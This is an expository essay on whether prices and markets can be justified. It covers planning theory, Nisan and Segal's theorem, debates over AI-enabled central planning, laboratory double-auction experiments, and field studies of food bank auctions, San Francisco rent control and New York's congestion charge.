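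Shalizi is just as critical of the idea that markets avoid a choice of values. Market demand gives more weight to the wishes of the rich, so adopting it as the goal is also a choice of values. He blames this weighting on gross inequality rather than exchange itself, and he thinks the case for markets is much better when people have roughly comparable amounts to spend. That is a political judgement, and someone who thinks large fortunes are deserved could reject it while accepting everything he writes about planning.

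Sometimes a plan has no use for prices. Shalizi (2012) points out in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to his critics, that if people's wants have a limit and the available resources can satisfy them completely, every shadow price falls to zero. Suppose the town could never use more than 40 batches of bread and 40 of cake. The bakery would need only 80 sacks and 120 hours, and more of either would be useless. It would still have to organise the baking, but people could take what they liked. Kantorovich's result therefore gives planners useful prices only when people want more than the resources can provide.

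### Nisan and Segal's theorem

Kantorovich assumed that the planner already has all the information. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (2006), the computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal asked instead what people would have to tell each other. They proved that any procedure that always finds the allocation with the greatest total value must also discover prices that support it. Prices support an allocation if, at those prices, each person likes their own share best and no other division of the goods would bring in more money.

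Suppose Ann values a bicycle at 7 and Ben values it at 4, and each knows only their own value. Total value is greatest if Ann gets the bicycle. An official could prove this to a stranger by announcing the number 5. Ann confirms that the bicycle is worth at least 5 to her, and Ben confirms that it is worth no more than 5 to him. The stranger then knows that Ann should have it, without learning either value. The number 5 is a supporting price, because Ann would buy at 5 and Ben wouldn't. Any other number from 4 to 7 would work too.

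It might seem that some cleverer conversation could reach the right answer without revealing such a number. For one item and two people, the proof that this is impossible goes like this:

1. Take any procedure that never gives the item to the wrong person, and suppose it has just given the bicycle to Ann.
2. Consider the lowest value Ann could have had and still said everything she said. Consider also the highest value Ben could have had and still said everything he said.
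3. Each of them speaks only from their own value and what they have heard. So if Ann had that lowest value and Ben had that highest value, the conversation would have been the same, and Ann would still have got the bicycle.
4. Since the procedure makes no mistakes, Ann's lowest possible value can't be below Ben's highest.
5. Any number between the two is a supporting price, and anyone who heard the conversation can calculate it.

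The proof assumes that Ann and Ben tell the truth, so Nisan and Segal's result would hold even if nobody exaggerated their needs. Economists often defend prices for a different reason, which is that they stop people from exaggerating.

Supporting prices can differ between buyers, and the price of a bundle can differ from the sum of the prices of its parts. Suppose a village hall is free for one afternoon and one evening. Ann needs both slots for a wedding worth 10 to her, and one slot alone is worth nothing to her. A choir wants one rehearsal, in either slot, worth 6. Total value is greatest if Ann gets both slots. To keep the choir away, each slot must cost the choir at least 6. If Ann faced the same prices, the hall could make at least 12 by selling the slots separately, but she would pay at most 10 for the pair, so no single price list supports giving her both. Two separate lists can support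 it, for example if Ann faces a price of 8 for the pair and 0 for one slot, while the choir faces a price of 7 for either slot or both.

With more items, the lists soon become unmanageable. Thirty items can form more than a billion bundles, and in general an exact procedure must find a price for every one. With 40 items and two bidders, Nisan and Segal calculate that any procedure guaranteed to do better than selling everything as one lot could require 164 years of continuous typing. These limits apply to markets as much as to planners. Prices for single items are enough in easier cases, such as when the items are substitutes for each other. When the items are identical, a good approximation needs very little communication, although finding the exact best allocation still needs a lot.

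Earlier economists had proved related results about simpler economies, without complications such as fixed costs. Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, tried to make Hayek's idea precise. They showed that competitive prices let people confirm that an allocation is Pareto efficient using the fewest numbers possible, at least among methods that meet a technical continuity condition. James Jordan proved that competitive prices are the only method that achieves this and is also "individually rational", meaning nobody ends up worse off than with their starting holdings. Like the Pareto principle, this condition rules out correcting unjust starting holdings.

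Nisan and Segal's theorem has no such condition, but it does depend on a choice of goal. The stated objective of their model is to find the greatest total value. A town that wants to give each household one loaf of bread, or to hand out loaves by lottery, doesn't need to discover any prices, because it doesn't need to know how much anyone values bread.

The theorem also applies to other kinds of value. If an official gives a weight of 3 to the poor person who bid for the blanket, it counts as worth 50 to the rich bidder and 60 to her, and the number 55 certifies giving it to her. In money, this amounts to a price of 55 for the rich bidder and about 18 for the poor one. Or suppose two wards each have a patient who needs the last intensive care bed, and the aim is to save as many years of life as possible. If one ward expects the bed to save seven years and the other expects four, a threshold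 of five years assigns it to the first. Mathematically, this threshold is a supporting price, but it is measured in years of life and no patient pays it.

Another possible reason to charge people is that they might lie. Nisan and Segal describe payments that would make honesty the best policy for self-interested people. In the bicycle example, Ann would pay 4, which is what Ben loses by not having the bicycle. Whether officials need such payments depends on how honest people are and whether anyone can check what they report. Hospitals, for instance, can examine a patient instead of asking for a bid.

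### Artificial intelligence and central planning

Shalizi also estimated how long calculating a plan for the whole Soviet economy would take. With the best general methods available in 2012, the time grew roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of variables. He supposed that a computer could plan for 12 million products in one second. But planners also need to know where each product should be, and with a thousand locations the calculation would take about a thousand years. Cockshott had claimed that planning was already feasible, but Shalizi replied that Cockshott's method only added up the resources a plan would use once somebody had chosen the plan. Shalizi's estimate is now old, and faster computers or better methods would reduce it. He expected planners to be able to handle a wider range of problems as computing power grew.

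*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), argues that artificial intelligence weakens Hayek's case because it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can use, and can process far more information than a human manager. In their model, a head office and two local managers put effort into a business, and whoever owns an asset has more reason to invest effort in it. If local knowledge can't be transferred to the head office, the total surplus is greater when the managers own the assets. If it can, central ownership produces a greater surplus, provided that coordination is valuable enough. For example, if a little extra effort by a manager achieves a fifth as much without the head office as with it, central ownership produces the greater surplus when coordination raises the return on effort by more than 60 per cent.

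One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain whose central computer told shops in the 1980s when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. But Mrs. Fields bought its flour and sold its cookies in markets, so it could calculate with market prices. Mises made the same point about the state-owned firms of his day. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, which would still fall short of a planned economy. They also expect some decisions to stay local, because rare situations leave little data, signals take time to travel, and people may want a human judge or doctor.

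In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that the effect could be the opposite. Much of the know-how in a franchise belongs to the head office, and a restaurant owner who could get the same skills from an AI system might no longer need the franchise. He also has "quibbles" about drawing conclusions on socialism from a model of a firm. The model allows either effect, depending on which kind of knowledge AI makes easier to move, and researchers could study that by looking at firms that adopt AI.

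A deeper objection, made by Zou (2025) in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, is that economic knowledge often arises only through decentralised action, and that a simulated price is not a market price. Perhaps nobody, including the customers themselves, knows what people would pay for seaweed bread until a baker tries to sell it. This is a good reason to doubt that a planner could work everything out in advance from existing data. It is less clearly a reason to doubt Lange's scheme, in which consumers make real purchases and a state bakery could sell seaweed bread. But that scheme lacks rival owners who risk their own money on ideas that a planning board would have turned down. How much a society would lose without them is an empirical question, and it might lose less if its planner could run millions of small trials.

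Nisan and Segal's theorem would also not apply to an AI system that could reliably predict what everybody wants, because the theorem is about people who know their own values and have to communicate them. As Nisan and Segal note, somebody with full information could choose the best allocation without using prices. Supporting prices would still exist, but the planner would not need to find them.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, doubts that AI could do all this, but his main worry is about power. In the early 1930s, a famine killed five million people in Ukraine. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation, and a better computer would have made him more effective. Acemoglu also worries that a few companies now control much of the world's information. He concludes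 that governments may need to regulate them to keep decisions decentralised, whereas Hayek's admirers have usually drawn the opposite lesson about regulation.

Suppose a computer could run an economy as well as markets do by any standard we chose. Someone who had opposed planning only because it was impossible would have to reconsider, but Acemoglu's objection would be as strong as before. Feasibility would not be a reason to start planning either, since a society that can do either still has to decide which it prefers. If it chose to plan, it would have to give the computer a goal, and Zou lists this among the problems of planning by AI. The computer could infer a goal from what people buy, which would favour people with more money, or from how they vote, which would raise the difficulties Arrow found. In either case, somebody would have to decide that policy should follow purchases or votes.

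## Laboratory experiments with markets

Hayek's argument about prices and scattered knowledge is hard to test in a real economy, because an economist who lacks that knowledge can't work out what the best use of resources would have been. She can do so in a laboratory, because she makes up the information herself. She privately tells each buyer how much a unit of an imaginary good is worth to that buyer, called the redemption value, and tells each seller what a unit costs. If a buyer with a value of 10 pays 7 to a seller with a cost of 5, the buyer gains 3 and the seller gains 2. Since she knows all the numbers, she can compare the total gain with the largest possible.

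Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, describes a market with five buyers, whose values are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain, or surplus, is greatest if the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields 24 − 9 = 15. At any price between 5 and 6, only these six people want to trade, so this is also the competitive equilibrium. Experimenters define a market's "efficiency" as its actual surplus as a percentage of the largest possible surplus.

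### Smith's auctions

Edward Chamberlin ran an early experiment of this kind in 1948. His buyers and sellers walked around and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices varied widely and the traders obtained only a fraction of the available surplus.

The American economist Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, changed two things. He used a double auction, in which any buyer can call out a bid and any seller an offer, and everybody hears both. He also reopened the market several times with the same values and costs so that traders could learn. He didn't pay his subjects, most of whom were undergraduates.

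In Smith's first test, eleven students were buyers with values between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven were sellers with costs in the same range. The theory predicted six trades at $2.00. Although each student knew only their own value or cost, they made five trades at an average of $1.80 in the first period and six at an average of $2.03 in the fifth. Prices moved strongly towards the predicted price in eight of the ten tests.

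The other two tests went less well. In one, every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the predicted price, so the theory implied that sellers would gain nothing. They held out for about 20 cents more. Smith later repeated this design with real money and a payment of five cents for each trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10.

In another of Smith's classroom experiments, only sellers could call out prices, as in most shops. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 early in the first period, then saw the price fall to $2.00. They refused high offers from then on, and prices stayed below the predicted $2.25 until Smith let buyers bid as well. This was a single class, and Smith wanted more experiments, but it suggests that a market that reaches the predicted price under one trading rule may not do so under another.

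### Traders that bid at random

In the late 1980s Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs. Sunder (2023) explains in *The importance of structural rationality* that they first ran a market with twelve people, mostly business students, for which the theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Prices soon settled near that range. Then they ran the same market with twelve copies of a one-line program. A seller's program set a random asking price between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and weren't designed to maximise anything.

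Prices fluctuated more than they did with human traders, but they ended up close to the prediction, and efficiency was about 99 per cent in both markets. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software before they published the result in 1993. They concluded that the high efficiency came mostly from the rules of the auction. Tubaro explains that buyers with high values tend to make high bids, and the auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer, so the traders with the most to gain usually trade with each other first.

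However, the programs had to be barred from trading at a loss. When Gode and Sunder let them bid without regard to values and costs, efficiency was low and prices didn't converge. They described the restriction as a budget constraint imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat object that a real budget wouldn't stop someone with 50 in her purse from paying 5 for a loaf that is worth 2 to her. To prevent this, market organisers would have to find out what every buyer thinks the goods are worth and confiscate any extra money. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the restriction is really an assumption that traders never accept a bad deal. This seems right, and Sunder now lists the judgement to avoid losses as an assumption alongside the freedom to refuse offers. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged in any useful sense, since in their own comparison prices varied about five times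 as much with random traders as with people.

Even so, random traders can help predict the effects of a policy. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, report that a legal maximum above the competitive price affects laboratory markets, although in theory it should make no difference because nobody needs to charge that much. They also report that a model with random traders accounts for many of the effects, though not all. Suppose a program with a cost of 60 picks its offers at random between 60 and 200, with every price equally likely. Its average offer is 130. If the law forbids prices above 100 and the program picks between 60 and 100 instead, its average offer falls to 80. A cap above the competitive price may therefore still shift money from sellers to buyers.

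### Results from thousands of classes

Many economics teachers now run double auctions on an online platform called MobLab. Records from 2013 to 2017 cover about 9,000 trading periods in seven countries. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers can each trade up to three units, and economic theory predicts 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114.

Across all versions, the first price in a period was on average 15 per cent above the prediction, but the last was less than 2 per cent above it. Efficiency averaged 81.5 per cent, well below Gode and Sunder's figure. Most of these classes traded for only one or two periods, and few students earned money from their choices. A statistical model fitted to the records suggests that efficiency would level off at about 92 per cent with more practice. About half of the lost gains came from trades that should have happened but didn't,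 and the rest from trades by people who would not have traded in equilibrium.

Prices differed little between countries. Students on the same platform also played a bargaining game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. The average offer in this game ranged from less than 30 per cent in Spain to about 37 per cent in Canada, though all the Spanish students were taking game theory, and such students tend to make lower offers. Local ideas of fairness seem to influence a bargain between two people more than they influence an auction. People will disagree about whether this makes auctions better.

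The good that students trade in these experiments disappears once somebody buys it. Inoua and Smith (2019), in *Classical Economics*, say that laboratory markets in such goods generally reach the greatest possible efficiency, but that resalable goods are different because buyers care about what the next buyer will pay. If buyers expect a rising price to keep rising, a bubble can form and grow for as long as they can borrow money. On this evidence, competitive prices are a safer prediction for goods that can't be resold, such as haircuts, than for resalable goods such as houses.

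### Who chooses the target

The experimenter decides how much each trader values the good and what counts as success, and both decisions affect what the results can justify. One way to organise Tubaro's market is for the six traders who can gain the most to trade at a price of 5.5. Another is to pair the buyer who values the good at 10 with the seller whose cost is 9, the buyer who values it at 8 with the seller whose cost is 7, and so on, with each pair splitting its gain equally.

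| | Six people trade | All ten people trade |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 15 | 5 |
| Efficiency | 100% | 33% |
| Buyers who get a unit | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gain of whoever gains least | 0 | 0.5 |

Tubaro uses the second arrangement to show that a market can be inefficient even if nobody trades at a loss. But someone who wants every buyer to have the good, or who cares most about whoever gains least, would prefer it to the first. They might change their mind if the six traders split their total gain of 15 equally among all ten people, giving each 1.5. The auction doesn't redistribute gains, however, and it can be 100 per cent efficient while four people gain nothing.

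Smith judged his markets partly by whether they excluded buyers with low values. This is reasonable if a low value means the buyer doesn't much want the good, but a low value could also be due to poverty, like the lower bid for the blanket. The experiment can't distinguish the two cases because buyers are given their values on a card.

Sunder points out that the efficiency figure also ignores how traders divide the gains. In another of Smith's tests, twelve sellers had costs of $4 or less and the predicted price was $10.75, so every seller stood to gain at least $6.75 at that price. The average price rose from $5.29 in the first period to $10.90 in the fourth. This supported the theory, but the rise in price also shifted money from buyers to sellers.

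The programs that traded in Gode and Sunder's experiment had no wants, so no trade could make them better off, yet their market was 99 per cent efficient. That percentage measures a benefit to somebody only if the values assigned to the traders correspond to something that matters to them.

Smith was aware of some of this in 1962. He called buyers' and sellers' surplus "rent" to avoid any suggestion about welfare, and he quoted Samuelson's remark that "we need not necessarily attach any social welfare significance to the result".

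But Smith then came close to attaching some. He considered the total rent that traders would get if everybody who wanted to trade at a given price could do so. In Tubaro's market this is 15 at a price of 5.5. At a price of 8 it is 18, but the traders could never obtain that much, because four sellers would want to sell and at most two buyers would want to buy. Smith showed that the competitive price minimizes this total, and added that rent "literally cries out for minimization in an efficient economic organization". That claim depends on a premise the mathematics doesn't supply, that no trader should get more than it takes to bring about the exchange. A seller who has worked hard to lower her costs might reject that premise.

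In Hausman and McPherson's schema, the first premise would be that society ought to seek the largest total gain, counting everyone's money equally, and the second would be that a double auction achieves this goal. These experiments support the second premise. More trading periods would make it more certain but would provide no evidence for the first.

### Mice and money

Some researchers use a different standard and test whether trading makes people behave worse. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment with healthy mice that laboratories no longer needed and would otherwise have killed. Participants who decided alone could take 10 euros and let a mouse die, or take nothing and save it. About 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. About 72 per cent of the sellers were willing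 to accept 10 euros or less. In a larger market, with seven buyers and nine sellers, about 76 per cent were.

Falk and Szech suggested that traders can share their guilt with a partner, and that seeing others trade makes trading seem more acceptable. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir gave a different explanation in 2023. Participants in the markets had several chances to trade, while those who decided alone chose only once. Bartling and his colleagues found that people who face the individual choice repeatedly also become more willing to take the money. This seems to account for most of the difference between the two groups.

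Also in 2023, Christoph Huber and colleagues published a much larger study of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They invited other researchers to propose experiments, chose 45 of the 95 designs at random, and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. But the effect varied between designs more than chance would explain, so no single experiment, including the one with mice, can reliably show the general effect. Competition is also broader than trade, since people compete for promotions and school prizes.

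Even if further work showed that trading makes people more willing to cause harm, calling this "moral erosion" would require judging that a mouse's life is worth more than 10 euros. Judged only by the money that traders gain, every sale in Falk and Szech's market was a success, and a market that killed every mouse could have been perfectly efficient. Smith's standard and Falk and Szech's would therefore rank the same trading in opposite ways, and we could not determine which standard to use from the record of who traded at what price.

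It would also be unclear what to do about the erosion of morals. Falk and Szech compared trading with deciding alone, but the people who decided alone were offered money too. So the experiment didn't compare having prices with having none. It also didn't test rationing, which might do moral harm of its own if people bribe officials or lie about their needs. Someone who cares about the mice could support a ban on selling them, or a law against killing them even when no money changes hands. Neither would be a reason to stop selling bread, unless the bread trade also harmed people outside the bargain or made people callous elsewhere in their lives.

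If trading had no effect on morals, that wouldn't justify every market either. Many people who object to selling votes would still object if the sellers remained as kind and honest as before.

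## Field studies of prices introduced or capped

Economists who study a real city can't rerun it with one rule changed, as an experimenter can with a laboratory market. When New York starts charging drivers, nobody can observe the same streets in the same month without the charge. Economists need a substitute for comparison, such as the same place a year earlier, a similar city, or a group of people the change happened not to affect. How far to trust an estimate depends largely on how good the substitute is. The advantage of field studies is that the people in them are actually hungry, looking for a flat or late for work, whereas a laboratory experimenter assigns participants their wants on a card.

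### Food banks that bid for food

Feeding America is a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 American food banks. Until 2005 it used a queue to allocate pounds of food in proportion to each food bank's need, which it estimated from local poverty and the size of the food bank's area. The economist Canice Prendergast helped to design the replacement system and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). In Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), he recalls a food bank director in Idaho who kept receiving potatoes when he already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America's head office had no way of knowing this, or which food banks were short of potatoes.

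Under the new system, Feeding America gives the food banks an internal currency called shares. Every day they bid shares for loads of food, and the highest bid wins. Shares can't be used for anything else, and a food bank that spends heavily on baby formula has fewer left to bid for pasta.

Suppose eight truckloads of equal weight, six of potatoes and two of cereal, arrive in a week for two food banks with equal need. Northtown's farmers already give it all the potatoes it can use. Southtown has few local donors and is short of everything. Under a queue based on pounds, each would get four truckloads. If each instead has 100 shares to bid with, Northtown might spend all of its shares on the cereal, at 50 a load, while Southtown gets all the potatoes for a few shares a load. Southtown then receives three times as much food as Northtown, and both may well prefer this to the queue's allocation.

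Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, found that food banks chose very different food from what they used to receive. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the reallocation made the food 21 per cent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year, and that food banks saved another $16 million a year by getting food from closer locations. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds of food.

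Some of these figures are better supported than others. Feeding America changed the system for its whole network, so no similar group of food banks kept the queue, and the main comparison is between before and after. That comparison is good evidence of the mismatch, because if food banks pick very different food as soon as they can choose, the old assignments can't have suited them well. It is weaker evidence about donations, which might have grown anyway. The 21 per cent measures the gain in value to the food banks. Whether the families who ate the food gained as much depends on how well the directors understood their needs.

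To recommend the system on this evidence, we need a premise such as "food ought to go where food banks most want it, once each has shares in proportion to the need in its area". The second half of that premise is an ethical judgement, which Feeding America built in before anyone made a bid by giving more shares to food banks in poorer areas. If the food banks had bid in dollars, the ones with the richest donors could have outbid the rest, as the rich bidder did for the blanket. If Feeding America had handed out shares according to how many volunteers each food bank had, the auction would have run just as smoothly, but the results would have been harder to defend.

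A food bank can't easily make its region poorer to get more shares, so Feeding America's way of allocating them came unusually close to the lump-sum transfers that the second welfare theorem requires. The system was also a partial exception to the Friedmans' claim that nobody can use prices for information without affecting who earns what. The price of cereal in shares reflects how scarce cereal is, but the shares don't go to the company that donated it or come from the family that eats it.

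Someone might still prefer the queue. If every hungry person has an equal claim to the same weight of food, the 72 per cent gap between small and large food banks is unjust, even if the large ones were satisfied with their cereal. Prendergast's figures don't refute this view, although seeing potatoes go unwanted in a warehouse might weaken someone's support for it.

### Rent control in San Francisco

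Feeding America introduced prices where there had been none, whereas rent control limits a price that already exists. In 1994, San Francisco's voters extended the city's rent control to small apartment buildings constructed before 1980, which protected their tenants from large rent increases. Similar buildings constructed later stayed exempt. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) used this cut-off as a natural experiment, because tenants' protection depended on when their building happened to be constructed. They used address records to follow both groups of tenants for years.

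"The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality ..." reports that rent control reduced tenants' mobility by 20 per cent and made them less likely to leave the city. Landlords whose buildings came under control reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent, by selling to people who moved in themselves or by redeveloping the buildings.

The comparison is strong for these two results because the two sets of buildings were alike in most ways except their date of construction. It works less well for rents in the rest of the city. Tenants in old and new buildings compete for the same vacant flats, so if the loss of rental housing raised rents everywhere, both groups would have faced the increase and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Diamond and colleagues had to infer the effect on rents from the amount of housing that landlords withdrew. In an earlier version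 of the paper, they estimated a citywide increase of 5.1 per cent. In the abstract of the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the lost housing "likely" raised market rents.

A research brief on the earlier version puts the total cost to tenants of this rise in rents, over all the years it would last, at $2.9 billion. Diamond and colleagues estimate that people who moved to the city later bear 42 per cent of that cost and people already living there in 1994 bear 58 per cent, or about $1.7 billion. The 1994 residents still appear to have gained overall, so the tenants whose rents the law controlled must have gained more than $1.7 billion. If they gained less than $2.9 billion, the law made tenants as a whole, including the newcomers, worse off even though it helped the 1994 residents. None of these sums includes landlords' losses.

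Two readers could accept all these estimates and still disagree about whether the law worked. One thinks that people who have built a life somewhere, with children in the local school and a job nearby, have a strong claim to stay there, so she judges the law a success mainly because tenants stayed. The other judges it a failure because of the 15 per cent, since he thinks a city ought to have as many homes to rent as it can, partly for the sake of people who don't live there yet. More data on San Francisco wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether a tenant's claim to her present home is stronger than the claim of someone who has yet to find one.

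The second reader can't rely on the 15 per cent, though, if he cares about the total number of homes rather than homes to rent. A flat that a landlord sells to a family is no longer available to rent, but it still houses the family, and a redeveloped site may hold more homes than before.

Beyond San Francisco, which is one city with one kind of law, Kholodilin (2024) reviewed studies of rent control from many places and periods in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*. He concludes that controls slow the growth of rents in the homes they cover but also have a range of harmful effects on others. A summary of the review by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research* (2024), counts 16 studies of the supply of rental housing, beginning with Glasgow in 1968–75. Twelve found that controls reduced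 supply.

Twelve out of sixteen is a clear majority, but the count weights careful and careless studies equally and combines different laws. A freeze on all rents gives landlords a stronger reason to sell than a rule that only limits increases for sitting tenants, and the four studies that didn't find a reduction may be about milder or better-designed laws. The review is evidence that a new rent control law would reduce rental housing, but estimating the size of the reduction in a given city requires details of the law and the local market.

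In *Rent Control*, an article for the same institute, Kholodilin (2024) also argues that the decision must rest on an objective and comprehensive cost-benefit analysis, and that "only when the net benefit is positive is the policy sensible". This rule is a value premise, close to Kaldor's compensation test. It allows a large enough gain to landlords and newcomers to outweigh the loss to a tenant who has to leave her home, even if nobody compensates her. It also requires the analyst to put a price on her security. If the analyst uses willingness to pay, her security will count for less the poorer she is. The first reader could accept Kholodilin's whole review and still reject this rule.

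### New York's congestion charge

On 5 January 2025, New York became the first American city to charge drivers for entering its centre. Car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and $2.25 at night, and truck drivers pay more. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and passengers of ride-hailing companies pay $1.50. Drivers on low incomes get half off after their first ten trips in a month. Road space was already scarce before the charge, but people got it by waiting in traffic rather than by paying.

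Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, measured speeds with data from Google Maps. Average traffic speed in the zone at peak times on weekdays rose 18 per cent, from 8.2 miles an hour in the months before the charge to 9.7 in the two months after. But traffic in most cities moves faster in January and February than in the autumn. To estimate what would have happened without the charge, the economists built a "synthetic" New York, a combination of Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore that tracked the real one before the charge. By this comparison, the charge raised speeds by 15 per cent.

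With more months of data, Cook and colleagues revised the figure to 11 per cent. They also found little or no effect on air quality, transactions at shops and restaurants, or the number of visitors to the zone. Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone, especially those that drivers use to reach it.

This last result shows why the economists had to compare New York with other cities. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) points out that New York has no obvious group of unaffected travellers or areas. If the economists had compared Manhattan with Brooklyn, they would have understated the effect, because the charge had sped up Brooklyn's traffic as well. Comparing New York with Philadelphia avoids this problem, but any other difference between the two cities could then affect the result.

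Estimates of the reduction in traffic vary with the place and the method. According to *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, cites a 15 per cent fall in Manhattan traffic, as reported by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the public body that runs the toll. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that there was about 21 per cent less car traffic near the boundary and that ambulance journeys were 63 to 70 seconds shorter. At about the same time, the fire department had told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which would have shortened journeys anyway. To account for this, the economists compared places close to the boundary.

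#### Who pays and who gains

In draft slides from 2025, Cook and colleagues estimate the daily effects on people in private cars. The savings per trip in this table follow from their totals:

| Private cars, per day | Tolled trips | Untolled trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average toll | $7.90 | none |
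| Net gain if an hour is worth $40 | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

At $40 an hour, the 2.8 minutes saved are worth about $1.90, so the average tolled driver loses about $6 on each trip. To break even, that driver would need to value time at $169 an hour, or $153 in the revised paper. The average untolled driver gains about 13 cents, but there are roughly a hundred untolled trips for every tolled one, so the total gains exceed the total losses. In the revised paper, drivers as a whole gain at least $14.3 million a week, not counting cleaner air or anything the city buys with the toll revenue.

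A verdict based on this total assumes, among other value premises, that tiny gains to many people can make up for larger losses to a few. Most people would accept this for some sums of money, but it is less obvious that saving somebody 12 seconds does them any good. Some philosophers also reject this kind of addition when the losses are serious, and a $6 loss is serious for some drivers, though trivial for others.

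Another premise is that everyone's time is worth $40 an hour. This values a cleaner's hour the same as a banker's, whereas a calculation based on what each would pay to save an hour would probably value the banker's more. Many people would welcome the equal treatment, but it doesn't follow from the traffic data. The amount matters too, because drivers as a whole break even at about $21 an hour. At $15 an hour, the figures in the table would imply a loss to drivers of about $600,000 a day, and the toll would be worthwhile only because of its other benefits, including the $2.2 million a day that those drivers pay to the MTA.

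Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) object that the charge falls much more heavily on people who drive their own cars than on taxi passengers or delivery customers. The slides by Cook and colleagues are consistent with this complaint. Taxi passengers pay about $1 on each tolled trip and save nearly two minutes. With time valued at $40 an hour, they gain about $113,000 a day in total, while private drivers on tolled trips lose $1.7 million. Ostrovsky and Yang call the uneven charge inequitable, which is a moral claim, and relatively ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. Someone who sees nothing unfair in the charge could still want to change it because it is relatively ineffective.

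The effects on rich and poor depend on what one measures. In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues found that drivers from neighbourhoods in every income group reached the zone 8 to 9 per cent faster. But the same toll takes a larger share of a small income. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* reports that visits from the lowest-income neighbourhoods fell by 4.3 per cent, while visits from higher-income ones didn't change. Both results can be true even though the total number of visits hardly changed. Weitzman's model predicts this difference between income groups, since a price discourages people more when money matters more to them.

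A fall in visits doesn't show how much anyone lost. Some who stayed away may have badly wanted to come, and others may have found a shop nearer home that suited them just as well. Poorer New Yorkers who take the bus or subway stand to gain from the revenue. Uebelacker (2026), in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, reports that the toll raised $500 million for trains and buses in its first year. To decide whether better buses for one poor household make up for a toll on another, the city needs a view about fairness as well as an estimate of both effects.

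It also needs to decide what the toll is for. Meyer and Colon (2026), in *MTA Lawyer To Judge*, describe its primary goal as paying for improvements to public transport. A toll so high that nobody drove into Manhattan would satisfy someone who wanted empty streets, but it would raise no money. The present toll reduces traffic and raises money. The rate for cars is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, and the two goals could conflict as it increases.

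#### The charge at the end of 2026

The charge was still in force at the end of November 2026, after nearly two years of attempts to stop it. In February 2025 the federal government, under President Trump, told New York to end the charge, which it had approved under President Biden. The state refused, and the MTA sued. A federal judge, Lewis Liman, ruled for the MTA in March 2026, and the Department of Transportation appealed in June. In July the court hearing that appeal rejected two suburban counties' request to pause the toll, but it had still not decided the appeal itself by the end of November. On 18 November the department offered cities $100 million in grants to reduce traffic and listed congestion pricing among the eligible projects. It later deleted the mention of congestion pricing from the announcement on its website.

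Colon (2026), in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, summarises the government's appeal. Its two main arguments are that the case belongs in a different court and that a federal agency may withdraw an approval it has given. Neither is about traffic. The government's lawyers wrote that it must be free to adjust to "changing circumstances or to changed priorities". A change of priorities is a change in the value premise, and it can reverse a recommendation without any new finding about speeds, vehicles or shops. The judges have to decide who had the authority to act on such a change, not whether the toll is a good idea.

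### Predictions that failed

Some arguments about these policies depended on predictions, and field evidence is most powerful when a prediction fails. Critics of New York's toll warned that it would hurt business in Manhattan, and many supporters would have reconsidered if it had emptied the restaurants. Card transactions show little or no effect, so anyone who opposed the toll only for this reason no longer has a reason to oppose it. The evidence doesn't affect the objection that the streets belong to everybody and nobody should pay to use them, because that objection never involved a prediction.

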